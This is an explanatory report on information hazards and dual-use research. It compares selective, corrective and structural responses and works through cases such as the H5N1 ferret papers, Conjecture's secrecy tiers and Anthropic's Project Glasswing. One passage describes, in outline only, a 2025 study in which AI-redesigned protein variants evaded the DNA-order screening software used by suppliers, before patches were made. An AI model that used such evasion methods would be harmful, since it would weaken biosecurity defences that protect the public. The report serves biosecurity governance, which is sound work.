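# Restricting Access to Dangerous Research Results, and the Alternatives

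## What is dangerous knowledge, and how can researchers respond to it?

Dangerous knowledge is true knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm. It can be a finding, a method, data or a working tool. Researchers usually produce it as a by-product of useful work. Virologists studying which influenza strains might start a pandemic learn things that a weapons maker could use, and engineers who test software for flaws find ways to break into it. Restricting access to such results to approved people is one of several possible responses, and it has drawbacks.

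In a selective response, researchers limit who learns a finding. For example, if a university laboratory found that a cheap tool opens a lock fitted to several million front doors, the director could tell only the manufacturer and locksmiths whose licences she has checked.

She could also leave the finding open and try a corrective response, which changes the rewards and penalties for people who produce, share or use a finding. The manufacturer might pay anyone who reports a flaw to it before telling others, a professional society might expel members who sell such tricks, and the courts might add a year to the sentence of a burglar who uses one.

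Or the manufacturer could replace the faulty part in every lock so that the trick no longer works, and a standards body could start testing new locks before shops sell them. Structural responses like these change institutions or technical defences so that dangerous findings arise less often or do less harm. The three labels are a working division rather than an established taxonomy, and some real measures fit more than one.

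### Information hazards and the dual-use problem

The usual technical term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term refers to the risk, not the information itself. The definition excludes false information, although that also does a lot of damage. It is otherwise very wide, and Bostrom's examples include a film review that gives away the ending and a rival job applicant who knew more. Dangerous knowledge, as discussed here, is a small and especially harmful part of that range.

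The term has since entered official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists information hazards among the reasons for uncertainty about how much AI systems help people make biological or chemical weapons. Studying this directly might spread harmful information or break a treaty, so researchers often measure how much a system helps with a similar but harmless procedure.

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both good and harmful ends. A great deal of science fits that description without troubling anyone. The dual-use problem is narrower, and Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gave it three conditions:

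1. Someone is choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or to spread existing knowledge more widely.
2. People could use that knowledge in both morally desirable and morally undesirable ways.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether the person may go ahead.

The third condition matters most, because under it the lock laboratory has a dual-use problem only if the prospect of burglaries leaves real doubt about whether it may publish. Douglas meant the definition to cover journal editors, funders and governments as well as scientists, whether they are deciding about a single study or a general rule such as censorship of journals. The problem can also arise before any finding exists, since the first condition covers creating knowledge as well as spreading it.

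### An idea, a method, a dataset and a tool

The lock laboratory has an idea (this lock opens without its key), a method (the steps), a dataset (which models and production years have the flaw) and a tool that opens the lock. It can release any of these and withhold the others, but the consequences differ a good deal depending on which it releases.

Bostrom distinguished data hazards, where specific details such as a weapon's blueprint are dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough because a capable person can work out the rest. Simply showing that something is possible can be the most useful hint. He also described attention hazards, which arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and an expert who points out the most potent one shortens the search.

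Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted this scheme to machine learning and asked who each kind of release helps. Ready-to-use software, which they call a product hazard, helps people with little skill or only a casual wish to do harm. Data, which as they use the term includes trained models and code, helps people with some technical ability but no good researchers of their own. Publicity helps people who had not realised that a technique could be useful to them.

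The remedies can conflict. If researchers stay quiet about the criminal uses of voice cloning, fewer criminals may think of them, but telephone companies may see no reason to build defences.

Researchers can publish some parts of a study and withhold others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how easily people can influence what AI search engines cite, reports its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content and other tools that would make manipulation easier. It argues that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first.

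*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar omission in biology. In 2013, a team reporting an apparently new type of botulinum toxin asked a journal for permission to leave out the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed.

Splitting has limits. Withholding the tool achieves little if a competent reader can use the published method to build another in an afternoon. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that look harmless separately become dangerous when combined. The danger may not be visible to any single laboratory.

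### From not doing the research to publishing everything

The laboratory's choices run roughly as follows, from the most closed to the most open:

- It never tests the lock.
- It tests the lock and tells nobody, which is secrecy.
- It waits to publish until the manufacturer has a repair ready. Computer security researchers call this coordinated disclosure: they tell those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a set delay.
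- It publishes the existence of the flaw and leaves out the steps, which is redaction.
- It gives the whole paper to approved locksmiths on stated terms, which is restricted access.
- It publishes everything.

The options between full publication and complete secrecy differ in kind, not only in degree. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, split any release into its content, timing and distribution. Redaction changes the content, delay changes the timing, and restricted access changes the distribution, so a laboratory can combine all three. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal for the life sciences, does roughly that, recommending criteria for redacting or delaying particular methodological details and, for high-risk datasets, secure platforms with several tiers of access. For AI safety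 research, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on claims that a result is hazardous.

Full publication is also less common than the word "open" suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few AI researchers always publish systems that others can run, and that many leave out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. Their reasons are often practical or commercial. Proposals to withhold something for safety therefore depart less from normal practice than their critics sometimes imply, though this does not show that normal practice is good.

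A finding's place on the list depends on who might misuse it, which is why Lewis and colleagues object to weighing openness against secrecy in the abstract. If the only plausible adversaries are a few sophisticated ones, they probably already know any easily discovered fact, or soon will, so sharing it adds little risk. But if there are many plausible adversaries and they are unskilled, most of them might never discover the same fact on their own, and publicizing it removes that obstacle.

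Lewis and colleagues also want the decision made early, before the experiment if possible. Once a paper reaches a journal, a public dispute over whether to publish it draws attention to the information that objectors want to hide. The boards that vet studies on human subjects are a precedent for reviewing research before it starts. Whittlestone and Ovadya think such early review may help in AI too, but they concede that much AI research produces very general capabilities whose uses are hard to foresee at the proposal stage.

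Every choice on the list except full publication holds something back, but Bostrom insisted that suppression is only one way to respond to an information hazard. He thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information far exceed its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. People can also insure against a loss, invest less in discovering or spreading certain kinds of information without banning anything, or release more information when the danger comes from a half-truth. A change of policy can also make information harmless. Bostrom's example is health insurance, where problems arise when one party to a contract knows more about the patient's prospects than the other. Under publicly funded universal health care, that knowledge no longer decides who gets cover.

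In this report's terms, the policy change is a structural response. Investing less is harder to classify. It is structural when a funder stops paying for a line of work, because that changes researchers' rewards. But a laboratory that declines a project has in effect chosen that nobody will learn the result, which is an extreme form of selection. Doing nothing and saying more fall outside the three responses, and both deserve consideration before any of them.

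### Who knows, who wants to, who can

For the lock trick to cause a burglary, someone has to know it, want to use it and be able to use it. Selective responses affect who knows the trick, corrective responses affect whether people want to use it, and structural responses mostly affect whether they can.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people learn the trick, one in a thousand of them would burgle with it, and half of those can get the tool and find a door that it opens. There would then be 50 burglars. If the laboratory tells only 2,000 locksmiths, there would be one, even if locksmiths are no more honest than anyone else. Penalties that halve the number of willing people would reduce the number of burglars from 50 to 25. If most doors had new locks, and one would-be burglar in twenty succeeded instead of one in two, it would fall from 50 to five. The factors multiply, so three measures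 that each halve a different factor cut the total to an eighth.

This calculation makes restriction look better than it is. One locksmith who talks can raise the number of people who know the trick from 2,000 back to 100,000 within a day, whereas a new lock stays in the door. The factors also aren't independent, because the people who most want to get in will look hardest for both the trick and the tool.

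Real misuse follows a similar path. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three steps from a new capability to lasting harm. Malicious people become aware of the capability, manage to deploy it, and find the returns good enough to continue. Each step offers a chance to intervene. They noted in 2019 that callers in the United States could easily fake a relative's telephone number, which made a cloned voice more useful to a fraudster. A telephone network that blocked faked numbers would make the fraud less profitable without changing what people know about voice cloning or how much fraudsters want money.

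Douglas distinguishes between resolving a dual-use problem and escaping it. A person can try to resolve it by assessing the likely uses of the knowledge and deciding whether to proceed, or escape it, for instance by developing a new safeguard that prevents misuse and leaves the good uses intact. He finds little support for a third course, which is to ignore the uses altogether. Escape is the most attractive option when it is available. Whether it is available is an engineering question, and for many findings nobody has such a safeguard.

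Corrective responses often have to start with the researchers. Most of the life scientists who answered the survey in *Unmet Expectations* thought about the risks of releasing information less than once a year, and reported that career pressures discouraged them from doing so. Vetting the people who read their papers would not address this inattention or the pressures behind it.

### Filters and sanctions

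Theorists of institutional design make a related distinction between filters and sanctions. A filter determines which people or options are included, while a sanction leaves these unchanged and adds a reward or penalty. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed principles of this kind in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996). Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design*, describes Pettit's position and calls filters "screens".

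Pettit advises looking for filters before using sanctions. For example, lawyers can remove a juror who has an interest in the outcome without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and the court then needs no heavy penalty or close surveillance to keep that juror honest. Sanctions strong enough to deter the most selfish person also affect everyone else. People who had never considered cheating may start to calculate whether it is worthwhile, or may resent the suspicion and begin to behave badly. Very harsh penalties may also discourage conscientious people from entering the field. Pettit would still use sanctions, and increase them for people who keep misbehaving, but he would design the system around people who are broadly willing to comply.

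Filters on people correspond to selective responses, and sanctions correspond to corrective ones. Filters on options fit less neatly. A new lock, which removes an option from honest and dishonest people alike, is a structural response.

Economists distinguish a similar pair of problems by what information is private. Macmillan's *Private Information*, a textbook chapter, explains that adverse selection arises when one party has private information about how things are, and moral hazard when one party has private information about what people do. A motor insurer faces adverse selection because it cannot see whether a new customer is a careful driver, which UC San Diego's *Asymmetric Information* calls a hidden characteristic. It faces moral hazard because it also cannot see how the customer drives once insured, which is a hidden action. The lock laboratory faces both problems. Burglars have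 a strong reason to apply for the paper, and a locksmith who was honest on the day of the check may run into debt a year later. Vetting addresses only the applicant's character and record at the time, so monitoring and penalties have to deal with what happens afterwards.

In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) argued that voters can sometimes do better by putting more effort into choosing representatives and less into monitoring them. This is more efficient when the two sides are likely to share objectives and when the representative faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and must act flexibly. Much of that describes a scientist with access to a hazardous result. But her model also requires a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, which a newcomer or a foreign applicant may lack. Voters can also remove a representative who disappoints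 them, but nobody can make a scientist forget a hazardous result, which counts against relying on selection alone.

### Where the responses overlap

A licence is both a filter and a sanction. The locksmith passes a check to get it, and afterwards has something to lose.

Nearly all current proposals for restricted access have this double character. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) proposes a register of the ways in which fraudsters manipulate people. Authenticated researchers and defenders could read the attack patterns, which criminals already know. Profiles of what makes a person susceptible would go only to vetted defenders, such as banks, victim-support organisations and police, under signed agreements that require them to keep audit logs and allow their access to be revoked. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes stricter controls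 on AI systems that do sensitive research. Trusted institutions could use these systems only through a monitored online service with identity checks and detailed audits. Anyone who made a dangerous request would lose access immediately, and there would be an effort to trace the people and institutions behind it. The monitored service is also a technical defence, because users never get a copy of the system itself.

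Structural and corrective responses also overlap. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that journals and universities review hazardous manuscripts before submission. Such a review would be a new institution. It would also control what readers learn and give authors who expect trouble at review a reason to choose another project.

The overlap makes such schemes hard to judge from their results. An official who finds no misuse among 2,000 licensed locksmiths cannot tell whether the checks stopped burglars from getting licences or the fear of losing a licence kept the locksmiths honest. Relaxing the checks would do little harm if the fear was responsible, but would let burglars in if the checks were.

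## How is access to a research result restricted?

Most fields have no standing procedure for showing a result to some people and not to others. Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, trace the position in the United States to a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985. It gives federally funded basic research two options, open publication or classification as a national secret. They consider classification impractical for findings from open, international laboratories, and the US government cannot classify foreign research in any case. A laboratory that wants something in between has to assemble it from several steps:

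1. Someone flags the finding as dangerous.
2. The researchers separate the dangerous part from the rest.
3. A person or body agrees to be the gatekeeper, who decides who gets access.
4. The gatekeeper checks each applicant.
5. Approved applicants receive what they need, in tiers and on stated terms.
6. The gatekeeper logs who received what and how they used it.
7. The gatekeeper sets a date or condition for wider release.

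### Flagging the finding

Access to a result can be restricted only if someone notices that it is dangerous, and the people who handle manuscripts often aren't looking for danger. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that responded, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor had reviewed such manuscripts without ever having heard the term. Authors can also bypass journals by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting papers. On the others, a dangerous paper could be public before anyone but its authors had read it.

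Screening for dual-use research need not take much time. Holtcamp reports that investigators who read 3,444 annual progress summaries sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) flagged 2.9% of them on a first pass. Another team flagged 1.6% of 734 research registration documents, then looked more closely and concluded that nobody could readily use any of that research to harm the public. A first pass produces false alarms, and someone with more expertise has to do the second reading.

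That second reader needs criteria. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on dual-use biology, proposed four in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Influenza research may need something other than ordinary publication if:

- it produces a strain that could cause substantial harm, for instance because it spreads more easily or causes worse disease;
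- the harm could come soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- misuse would take little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

The board left open whether a study must meet all four, and conceded that each involves judgement. Imperiale and Relman object that criteria written for pathogens miss other kinds of work. One of the most disputed papers of the 2000s presented a mathematical model of a contaminated milk supply. The research involved no work with microbes, so a laboratory safety committee would have had no reason to review it.

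### Separating the dangerous part

If the authors cannot isolate the part that makes a study dangerous, they have to restrict the whole paper. Readers outside the approved group then cannot check the conclusions or use them to develop a defence.

Biologists used to attach code, data and protocols to an article as supplementary files, but they increasingly deposit each in a specialized repository. Smith and Sandbrink see this as an opportunity to control access, because a laboratory can publish its article in full and set a different level of access for each of the other pieces. Reviewers can see everything during peer review. The repository can also publish a description of a restricted item for others to find and cite, so its creators still get credit.

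A laboratory can also let outsiders use a piece without handing it over. Smith and Sandbrink discuss several ways of sharing:

| Way of sharing | What the outside researcher gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Access-controlled repository | The file itself, after approval | Nothing from those approved |
| Code-only access | The results of running an analysis on the data | The data |
| Programming interface | Answers to permitted queries | The full model or dataset |
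| Simulated, partial or redacted data | A safer stand-in on which to test the analysis | The dangerous records |
| Checksum | A short code computed from the data file, which changes if anyone alters the file | The whole file |

Someone who downloads a file from a repository can copy it, leave it on an unlocked laptop or send it to a colleague. Allowing users only to submit queries gives them much less to lose or steal, but it also prevents them from checking the raw data for mistakes, which is a large part of why other scientists want data.

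Modular sharing works best when the dangerous part is a by-product, such as a large data file supporting a conclusion that is safe to publish, and less well when the method is the discovery. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, argued that removing key data or methods prevents peer review and later research.

### Choosing a gatekeeper and checking applicants

Without a gatekeeper, requests go to the researchers, who have no good way to vet strangers and no common standard for refusing them. Imperiale and Relman want the decision made by a group that includes scientists, policy and security specialists, and representatives of the public, and certainly not by the researcher alone. The same group could judge both whether a finding needs restriction and who may see it. They would rather keep the information outside government, because scientists, especially foreign ones, may not trust the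 government to hold it. They suggest that scientific societies might hold it instead. They also think that all members of the group would probably need a national security clearance, which seems likely to make it less international than the rest of the proposal implies.

They name two groups with a legitimate need for access: people who work for government agencies responsible for public, animal, agricultural or environmental health and security, and scientists who could use the information to increase its benefits or reduce its risks. Both would need quick decisions. For a health laboratory during an outbreak, waiting three months for data would be little better than being refused.

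Medical research already restricts access to some data. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds records from general practices across the United Kingdom, screens applicants and reviews a protocol for each study. Smith and Sandbrink report that it admits only genuine researchers with trustworthy funders and a plan that benefits the public. GISAID, a leading platform for sharing influenza and coronavirus sequences, has users sign an agreement that doesn't require them to state the purpose of their research. Such an agreement creates obligations, but it does little to help a gatekeeper spot someone with a bad purpose.

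A restricted repository is effectively open if nobody checks the people who apply for access. Strict checks have drawbacks too. Researchers have complained that getting access to dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, is needlessly difficult. Gatekeepers who rely on an institution's track record will also tend to favour well-known universities in rich countries. It is harder to determine how often vetting admits the wrong people.

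### Terms, logs and an end date

People approved for access can still pass the material on. The terms of access can therefore limit its use to a stated purpose, forbid sharing, require secure storage and let the gatekeeper withdraw access. Access can be divided into tiers, with stricter terms for more dangerous material. With only one tier, the gatekeeper must either put a student who wants a summary table through a full review or give the most dangerous file to anyone who qualifies for the table.

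Without a log, a gatekeeper who finds a restricted file on a public website cannot tell which recipient to ask about it. Logs are also the only way to notice odd behaviour as it happens. They record more when users work on the custodian's server, where the custodian can see every query, than when users receive a copy of the data and work on their own computers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives two reasons for managing access: it makes misuse less likely, and it provides a basis for this kind of oversight of how people use a tool.

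The last step, which is easy to forget, is deciding when the restriction ends. David Relman told the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that any attempt to prevent dissemination completely would inevitably fail. He thought a restriction should allow time for research that reduces the danger, after which everyone could have the information. For influenza, NSABB suggested delaying the release of a finding until countermeasures are tested and widely available. A fixed date is simpler to apply than a condition like this, but it may come before a vaccine is available. If the gatekeeper sets neither a date nor a condition, the restriction continues by default, even after the information has leaked or the danger has passed.

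### The H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–2012

In the dispute over H5N1 influenza, officials, editors and authors all accepted a plan for restricted access and then found nobody to run it.

H5N1 is a bird flu that people rarely catch and seldom pass to each other. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) describes how two US-funded teams made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his results to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*. Both thought the work would help health authorities prepare for a pandemic.

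Officials flagged the H5N1 experiments very late. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on NSABB, recounts that White House security staff raised concerns with the health department after seeing the finished manuscripts, and the department then asked the board for advice. She thought the experiments plainly belonged to categories that experts had said needed scrutiny as early as 2004, and that someone should have assessed them at the design stage.

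In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Researchers who needed those details would get them separately. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*), so the plan needed the consent of the authors and editors. The authors agreed reluctantly. The editors agreed on condition that the relevant researchers could still get the full results, and *Science* asked the government for a "written, transparent plan" for providing them. Officials said they were working on a secure system.

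Four months later they had no such system. Export control is the best documented of several obstacles. Export-control law limits sending technology with possible weapons uses abroad, and it covers information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost this exemption by agreeing to hold details back. When the board met again in March 2012, its foreign experts could read the revised manuscripts only because the US and Dutch governments had issued special export licences. Even then, they had to read paper copies and return them. A system that served flu laboratories around the world would have faced the same problem with every foreign applicant.

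Freedom-of-information law would have complicated having a federal agency hold the restricted data. According to the National Academies, anyone may request unclassified records that a federal agency holds, even if the government does not own the information, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The law does not cover data that stay with the researchers. It is unclear how much the law mattered in 2012, since Michael Imperiale, a board member, recalled only "various legal and security impediments".

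Kenneth Berns, another board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The head of NIH, Francis Collins, had also told the board, on legal advice, that it had no authority to redact manuscripts itself.

Accounts of what NSABB members heard in March differ. According to NSABB's report, officials had not yet found a way to share the results with only some people but were still looking. Imperiale remembered hearing that this would not be possible. Either way, members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

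The board had other reasons for its reversal besides the missing channel. The revised manuscripts added information and clarifications, including about when the altered virus killed ferrets. Members had seen new epidemiological findings and received a classified briefing. At the end of a WHO meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials had called for full publication. Holtcamp reports a consensus on the board that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, while Berns put more weight on the failure of redaction. Nobody knows how the board would have voted if a working channel had existed.

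*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. Fouchier's paper took longer because the Dutch government kept its export controls in place after the US government had accepted full publication. *Science* published it on 22 June. Both papers included the methods that the board had first wanted to withhold.

The process also did harm. Because the board met in secret, its members could not correct the inaccurate leaks and uninformed commentary that appeared without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Ehrlich thought this damaged the board's credibility and proposed replacing it with an independent commission.

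Afterwards the participants mostly gave up on restricted access. *Nature* adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them to selected readers. Campbell asked who would hold the data, who would choose the readers and by what criteria, and how a university could keep such material confidential. A US policy of March 2012 allowed funding agencies to ask researchers for voluntary redactions, but according to the White House science office, no agency had reported using this option by June 2017. The case is therefore strong evidence that a restricted-access channel is hard to set up at short notice, but since nobody ever opened one, it provides no evidence on whether such a channel would prevent misuse.

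### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening, 2025

Another team set up its channel before publishing. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software would miss them. Working entirely on computers, they used publicly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding sequences through screening programs that DNA suppliers use. The programs did not reliably detect the variants.

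The team chose coordinated disclosure and developed patches with the suppliers and software makers before publishing. The patched programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to keep their original function. This figure depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, because the team did not make any of the proteins. Detection remained incomplete, as Science Media Centre Spain (2025) also noted.

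Everyone can read the article in *Science*, but its authors judged some of the data and code too easy to misuse to put in a public repository. They gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, to hold and release in tiers according to hazard. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that, among other things, forbids them to disclose the material. An endowment pays for storage and review. The scheme also has rules for declassifying material once the risk has fallen, and for handing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after it.

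The arrangement avoids several of the problems of 2012. A willing gatekeeper was in place on the day of publication and had funding for the work. Because the gatekeeper is a private body outside the United States, a freedom-of-information request to a US federal agency would not cover its files. The export control problem is less clearly solved. Because the restricted files are not openly published, sending them abroad may still require a licence in some cases.

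The study was also easier to split into public and restricted parts. Its main message, that screening had a weakness and that patches reduced it, is useful without the sequences. In 2012, by contrast, flu researchers wanted the details that worried the board, because they hoped to look for the same changes in wild viruses.

A skilled person could attempt similar work without applying to IBBIS, because the design tools are public and the article explains the general idea. The restriction mainly hinders people who could not do that work themselves, and it gives suppliers time to improve their software. Whether it also serves honest researchers depends on how many apply, how many IBBIS turns away and how long they wait for an answer.

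### When the learner is a model

Some biological data are dangerous mainly because of what an AI model could learn from them. Smith and Sandbrink give the example of data from large experiments on how thousands of mutations affect a virus. Vaccine designers need such data, but the data also become more useful to someone who wants to do harm as computational methods improve.

Several organisations have proposed graded access to such data and to the tools that learn from them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two of the proposals: a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data, and Carter and Butchello's report on the tools. Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI, an American security organisation, and drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. They want to base access on how risky a tool is and to balance security against fair access for legitimate users. CEPI,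 a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers for the data and AI tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform for vaccine makers, researchers and health officials.

Jaime Yassif of NTI recommends concentrating on the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years to train more powerful models. This is practical because the owners of those datasets can still decide how to release them, whereas nobody can recall sequences that have been on public servers for 20 years.

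The access procedure needs changes when the recipient intends to train a model. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a university team, which trains a model on restricted data and posts the model online. The team has kept every file secure, but anyone who downloads the model benefits from what it learned. The terms therefore have to cover the trained model as well as the data, and the log has to record which datasets each model was trained on. Code-only access also protects less than usual, because a training run produces a model that may retain much of what made the data sensitive, whereas an ordinary analysis might produce a table of averages. Withdrawing access is harder too, because deleting the dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

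Restricting access to training data can still work after a small leak, because training usually takes data in bulk. A few leaked records would help a model builder much less than a leaked protocol would help a laboratory worker.

Yassif regards it as an open question whether the controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a much wider range of biological data. A narrow rule would not affect most biologists, but a model might learn some of the same patterns from data on related animal viruses. A wide rule would prevent this but require many more biologists to apply for data they need for harmless work.

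## How do AI laboratories choose who gets dangerous findings and capabilities?

AI laboratories restrict access to both findings and capabilities. Anyone who understands a finding, such as a technique that makes training cheaper, can use it, so a laboratory cannot withdraw it after sharing it. A capability, such as skill at breaking into software, is part of a model that usually stays on the company's computers. Customers send requests to the model, and the company can cut off those who misuse it. Laboratories have mostly kept dangerous findings to themselves but have developed elaborate schemes for sharing dangerous capabilities with approved users.

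### Early policies on findings

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied how to make very advanced AI safe, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Staff would keep most new results inside the institute unless they specifically decided to release one. MIRI worried that insights into safe AI might also help others build powerful AI sooner. Soares also expected researchers to think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

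In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that this line of research had largely failed, and it moved its main effort elsewhere. By 2024 it was focusing on policy and public communication. Most of the research had stayed private, so outsiders could not check how dangerous it was or why it failed.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it published a small version and withheld the full one, which was more than ten times larger, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let some outside researchers use the larger versions to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

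OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. Other researchers had also trained similar models by then. In 2020, OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, which let the company cut off abusers and protected a commercial product.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

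Conjecture, a London AI safety company, set out a much more detailed procedure in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. An example is code that trains networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in techniques that other people had already published, because that interest might draw attention to them, which is a case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

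At Conjecture, every project is secret, private or public. Only individuals on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or everyone at Conjecture and one other laboratory. Anyone may know about a public project. A coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows about all the secret and private projects.

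| Change of level | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader, once the proposer has made a case |
| Public to private | Conjecture advises against this change, because it is hard to take information back |

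These rules favor secrecy. Anyone can ask to begin a project as secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. One member's objection can stop a project from becoming public. Before sharing a secret with someone new, a member consults the project leader and gives the others a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto a newcomer even if everyone else accepts them.

Conjecture limits the number of people who know each secret because, in its words, "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%. It is 74% if each person is 99% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. These figures assume that people leak independently. In practice, the same careless habit or bad week may affect several colleagues at once, which would make the chance of no leak somewhat higher.

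Conjecture restricts projects and code repositories rather than individual insights, because an employee can more easily remember that a whole project is secret than which 40 of its ideas are. This also makes a good deal of harmless material secret. Members can limit this by agreeing in writing on a list of facts that they may share more widely.

Under Conjecture's rules, anyone who deliberately leaks information loses their job, including senior managers, while people who make honest mistakes can expect leniency. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture designed the rules to prevent accidents rather than to stop spies, and planned to review them every quarter. Outsiders have little evidence of how well the rules work, because a project that stays secret leaves no public trace.

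### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Larger laboratories also review papers before publication, but they have said much less about how. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" without saying which reason applied to which omission.

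In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, generative AI papers it considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade more people to publish anything. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than a rival, and another that revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

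From outside, a paper withheld for safety looks the same as one withheld for profit. Both motives can apply to the same paper, since a cheaper way to train a model is valuable to a competitor and possibly to a criminal. The details of a restriction give some indication of the motive. If safety is the reason, the laboratory should be able to name a harm, tell the people who could prevent it, and say when the restriction will end. A six-month delay gives the laboratory a lead but does little for anyone else if nobody uses the time to fix the problem.

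### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's alternative, which was to give the model first to organisations that look after the most important software, so that they had a head start on repairing their code. Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

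Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing in June, from more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. These criteria select organisations that need protection, but they are less useful for judging whether each employee who uses the model is trustworthy.

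Members used the model directly, through Anthropic or a cloud provider, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

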